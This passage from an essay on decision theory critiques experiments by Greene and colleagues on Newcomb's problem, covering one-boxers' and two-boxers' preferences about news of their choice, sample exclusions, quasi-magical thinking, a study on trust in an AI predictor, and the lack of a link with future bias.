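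After choosing, participants imagined waking up the next morning, briefly unable to remember what they had decided. They said which decision they would prefer to learn they had made. If you fully trust the machine, you should expect to have $1,000,000 if you refused and $1,000 if you didn't, so the news that you refused is better by $999,000.

Based on earlier surveys, Greene and colleagues expected one-boxers to be in the majority. Of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem in 1974, 74% one-boxed, as did 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larsson and 65% of the 40 in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992).

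Greene and colleagues recruited 343 people in the United States for their first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For the second, they recruited 320 through Prolific, a similar service. They excluded anyone who failed the attention checks or got a comprehension question wrong, which left 99 in the first experiment and 92 in the second. In the first, 84 of the 99 refused the $1,000, while 61 of the 92 in the second took it.

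| | Preferred to learn they took the $1,000 | Preferred to learn they refused it |
|---|---|---|
| First study, took it (15 people) | 9 (60.0%) | 6 (40.0%) |
| First study, refused it (84 people) | 8 (9.5%) | 76 (90.5%) |
| Second study, took it (61 people) | 56 (91.8%) | 5 (8.2%) |
| Second study, refused it (31 people) | 1 (3.2%) | 30 (96.8%) |

Greene and colleagues conclude that two-boxers who aren't philosophers generally don't distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn. The second study supports this much better than the first. In the first study, nine of the 15 two-boxers preferred the news that they had two-boxed. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 36% to 80%, so we can't tell which news most two-boxers prefer. Greene and colleagues' statistical test doesn't resolve this, because it tests only whether people's choices are associated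 with their preferences about news. It would have found a significant association even if nine of the 15 had preferred the news that they had one-boxed, because one-boxers were so much keener to hear that news.

The first study contains a hint of the predicted pattern. Eight one-boxers (9.5%) wanted to hear that they had taken the $1,000. That makes little sense on either theory if you trust the machine, so the percentage gives a rough idea of how often people answer carelessly or misread the question. Among two-boxers, 40% gave two answers that differed, so a minority of them may have had the causalist's preferences. In the second study, only five one-boxers and one two-boxer gave differing answers, which is too few to support a comparison.

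### Why the majority switched

Greene and colleagues changed three things between the studies. They moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific, and they added a sentence saying that the machine bases its prediction on information it collects about you before you arrive. They also asked four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two. The original two covered only cases in which the machine is right, and the new ones covered cases in which it is wrong.

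They think the extra questions mattered most. Shafir and Tversky had also explained that their predictor was a computer program that used a database of earlier choices, and most of their participants still took one box. If you think only about correct predictions, you compare $1,000,000 with $1,000. When you are asked about a wrong prediction, you are reminded that you could take the $1,000 and have the million as well, because the million is either in your account already or it isn't.

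This explanation draws on Greene and colleagues' suspicion that people one-box because they treat two very strongly correlated things as causally connected, and so act as if refusing the $1,000 could put the million in their account. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that people act on a belief in magic that they wouldn't endorse if asked.

CDT can recommend refusing the $1,000 even if you only slightly suspect a causal connection. Suppose you give a probability of *c* to the hypothesis that your choice determines whether the million is in your account. Refusing the $1,000 then gains you *c* × $1,000,000 on average and costs you $1,000, so CDT recommends refusing whenever *c* is above 0.1%. Greene and colleagues cite Dilip Ninan, who argues on similar grounds that people can be drawn to one-boxing without having evidentialist intuitions. Neal excludes such doubts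 by definition, requiring that participants have strong enough evidence about the set-up to ignore the possibility of being mistaken, but it is hard to give anyone that evidence in a short story about a game show.

If this is right, a majority for one-boxing lends little support to EDT, because many one-boxers may be causalists who suspect that their choice has an effect. But the experiments don't establish this explanation. All three changes came at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The extra questions may also have changed who remained in the sample, since people who can work out all four payoffs may be more likely to notice that taking the money always pays $1,000 more. And if two questions about correct predictions nudged people towards one-boxing, questions about wrong predictions may have nudged them the other way by making the machine seem less accurate than its record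 suggests.

The exclusions also limit how far either study's results apply to people in general. Each study excluded 71% of its participants, some possibly for misunderstanding a second, unrelated story about a pill. This was a reasonable way to ensure that the rest understood the problem, but it left an unusually careful minority.

### Other reasons for wanting to hear that you two-boxed

People like to stand by their decisions, and participants answered the question about news immediately after choosing, so they may have heard it as "Are you happy with your choice?" Someone who has just decided that taking the money is sensible may hope to hear that they did the sensible thing, even if that news suggests they will get less money. This would also explain why nearly all the one-boxers in the second study gave matching answers, though EDT predicts those answers anyway.

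Another difficulty is that the story leaves open whether you have checked your account since the show. If you imagine that you already know your balance, you should hope that you took the $1,000, just as someone who has seen inside the opaque box should hope that they took both boxes.

Two-boxers might also have doubted the machine. The comprehension questions tested whether participants understood the payoffs, not whether they believed the machine was accurate. But with stakes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, refusing is the better news even if the machine is only slightly better than chance, so it would take a lot of doubt to change that.

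Doubt matters much more when the stakes are closer together, as in Naito and Shirado (2026), *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. In their main experiments, one box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing, and participants kept what they won. Between 41% and 45% took only the uncertain box when told that an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had determined its contents. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was. In the second experiment, they guessed on average that it would be right about 62% of the time, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates.

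With these payoffs, one-boxing is better news only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, one-boxing has a news value of $1.86 and two-boxing has a news value of $2.14. So a participant with average beliefs should have preferred to learn that they had taken both boxes, and according to EDT, they should have taken both. Naito and Shirado studied what people chose rather than what they hoped to learn, but their results show why an experiment on two-boxers' hopes also needs to measure their trust in the predictor.

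A better test could ask participants to make their own choice, then imagine that a friend they want to be rich has already faced the same machine, and say which choice they hope the friend made. When answering about the friend, they would have no decision of their own to defend. Researchers could also ask participants how likely the million is to be in the account given each choice, and then look only at two-boxers who regard their choice as strong evidence of whether it is there.

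### People's answers and the causalist's preferences

Even if better experiments gave the same result, they wouldn't show that a consistent causalist should hope to have two-boxed. If you trust the machine and care only about money, hoping to learn that you took the $1,000 means hoping to learn that you are almost certainly $999,000 poorer. A survey can show that many people have this hope, but not that it fits their other beliefs and desires. They might have overlooked what their choice reveals, or they might care about something other than money, such as having chosen well.

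The results are more relevant to claims about why people choose as they do. Greene and colleagues say it would have been impressive if ordinary two-boxers had reasons like those of causal decision theorists, and they infer that something else motivates ordinary two-boxers. Simple dominance reasoning could be enough, because you can see that taking the money always pays $1,000 more without considering what you would like to learn about yourself.

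But Greene and colleagues go too far when they suggest that people "lack the capacity to distinguish choice from news-item preferences". One question, asked straight after the choice, shows at most that people don't draw the distinction without help. They might well draw it if someone first asked them what they expected to find in their account. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone felt torn as Joyce describes, and anyone who did would still have had to pick one of the two answers.

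### Two-boxing and future bias

The same participants answered a question about future bias. They imagined that doctors had successfully treated them for a fatal genetic disease, and that they had to take a pill sometime in the following year to stay healthy. The pill causes pain in one version and pleasure in the other. In the scenario, they wake up unable to remember whether they have taken it. Participants said whether they would prefer to have taken it in the last six months or to be due to take it in the next six, or that they had no preference.

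Greene and colleagues expected more future bias among two-boxers because two-boxers disregard the prediction on the grounds that they can't affect it, and one explanation of future bias is that we care less about past pains and pleasures for the same reason. Latham and colleagues (2020), in *Future bias in action*, found some support for this explanation in a survey of 1,462 people. Participants showed less future bias when they imagined being able to affect their past experiences, but they still showed a substantial amount, so our inability to change the past probably isn't the whole explanation. Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, describes an agent who must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future, and argues that such cases block attempts to defend future bias as a useful rule of thumb based on the direction of causation.

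The experiments found no association between two-boxing and future bias:

| | Future-biased two-boxers | Future-biased one-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 30 of 84 (35.7%) |
| Second study | 23 of 61 (37.7%) | 13 of 31 (41.9%) |

Across the studies combined, 38% of two-boxers and 37% of one-boxers were future-biased. This makes a strong link unlikely, but samples of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. Future bias was also much rarer in both groups than in several earlier studies, which found it in 75% to 80% of people. Greene and colleagues suspect that relief at surviving a fatal disease made the timing of the pill seem less important. If so, a link might appear with a different story.

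The absence of a link wouldn't show that "time bias" is the wrong name for the causalist's change of attitude. The pill question measures whether people care less about experiences once those experiences are over, which isn't what changes for the causalist. The experiments also classify people by whether they two-box, and very few of the two-boxers reported the change of attitude.

Greene and colleagues themselves doubt that the result counts strongly against the explanation based on our inability to change the past. They point out that you can regard evidence about the past as irrelevant to a decision and still care very much about what happened. A two-boxer who hopes to learn that they one-boxed has both attitudes.
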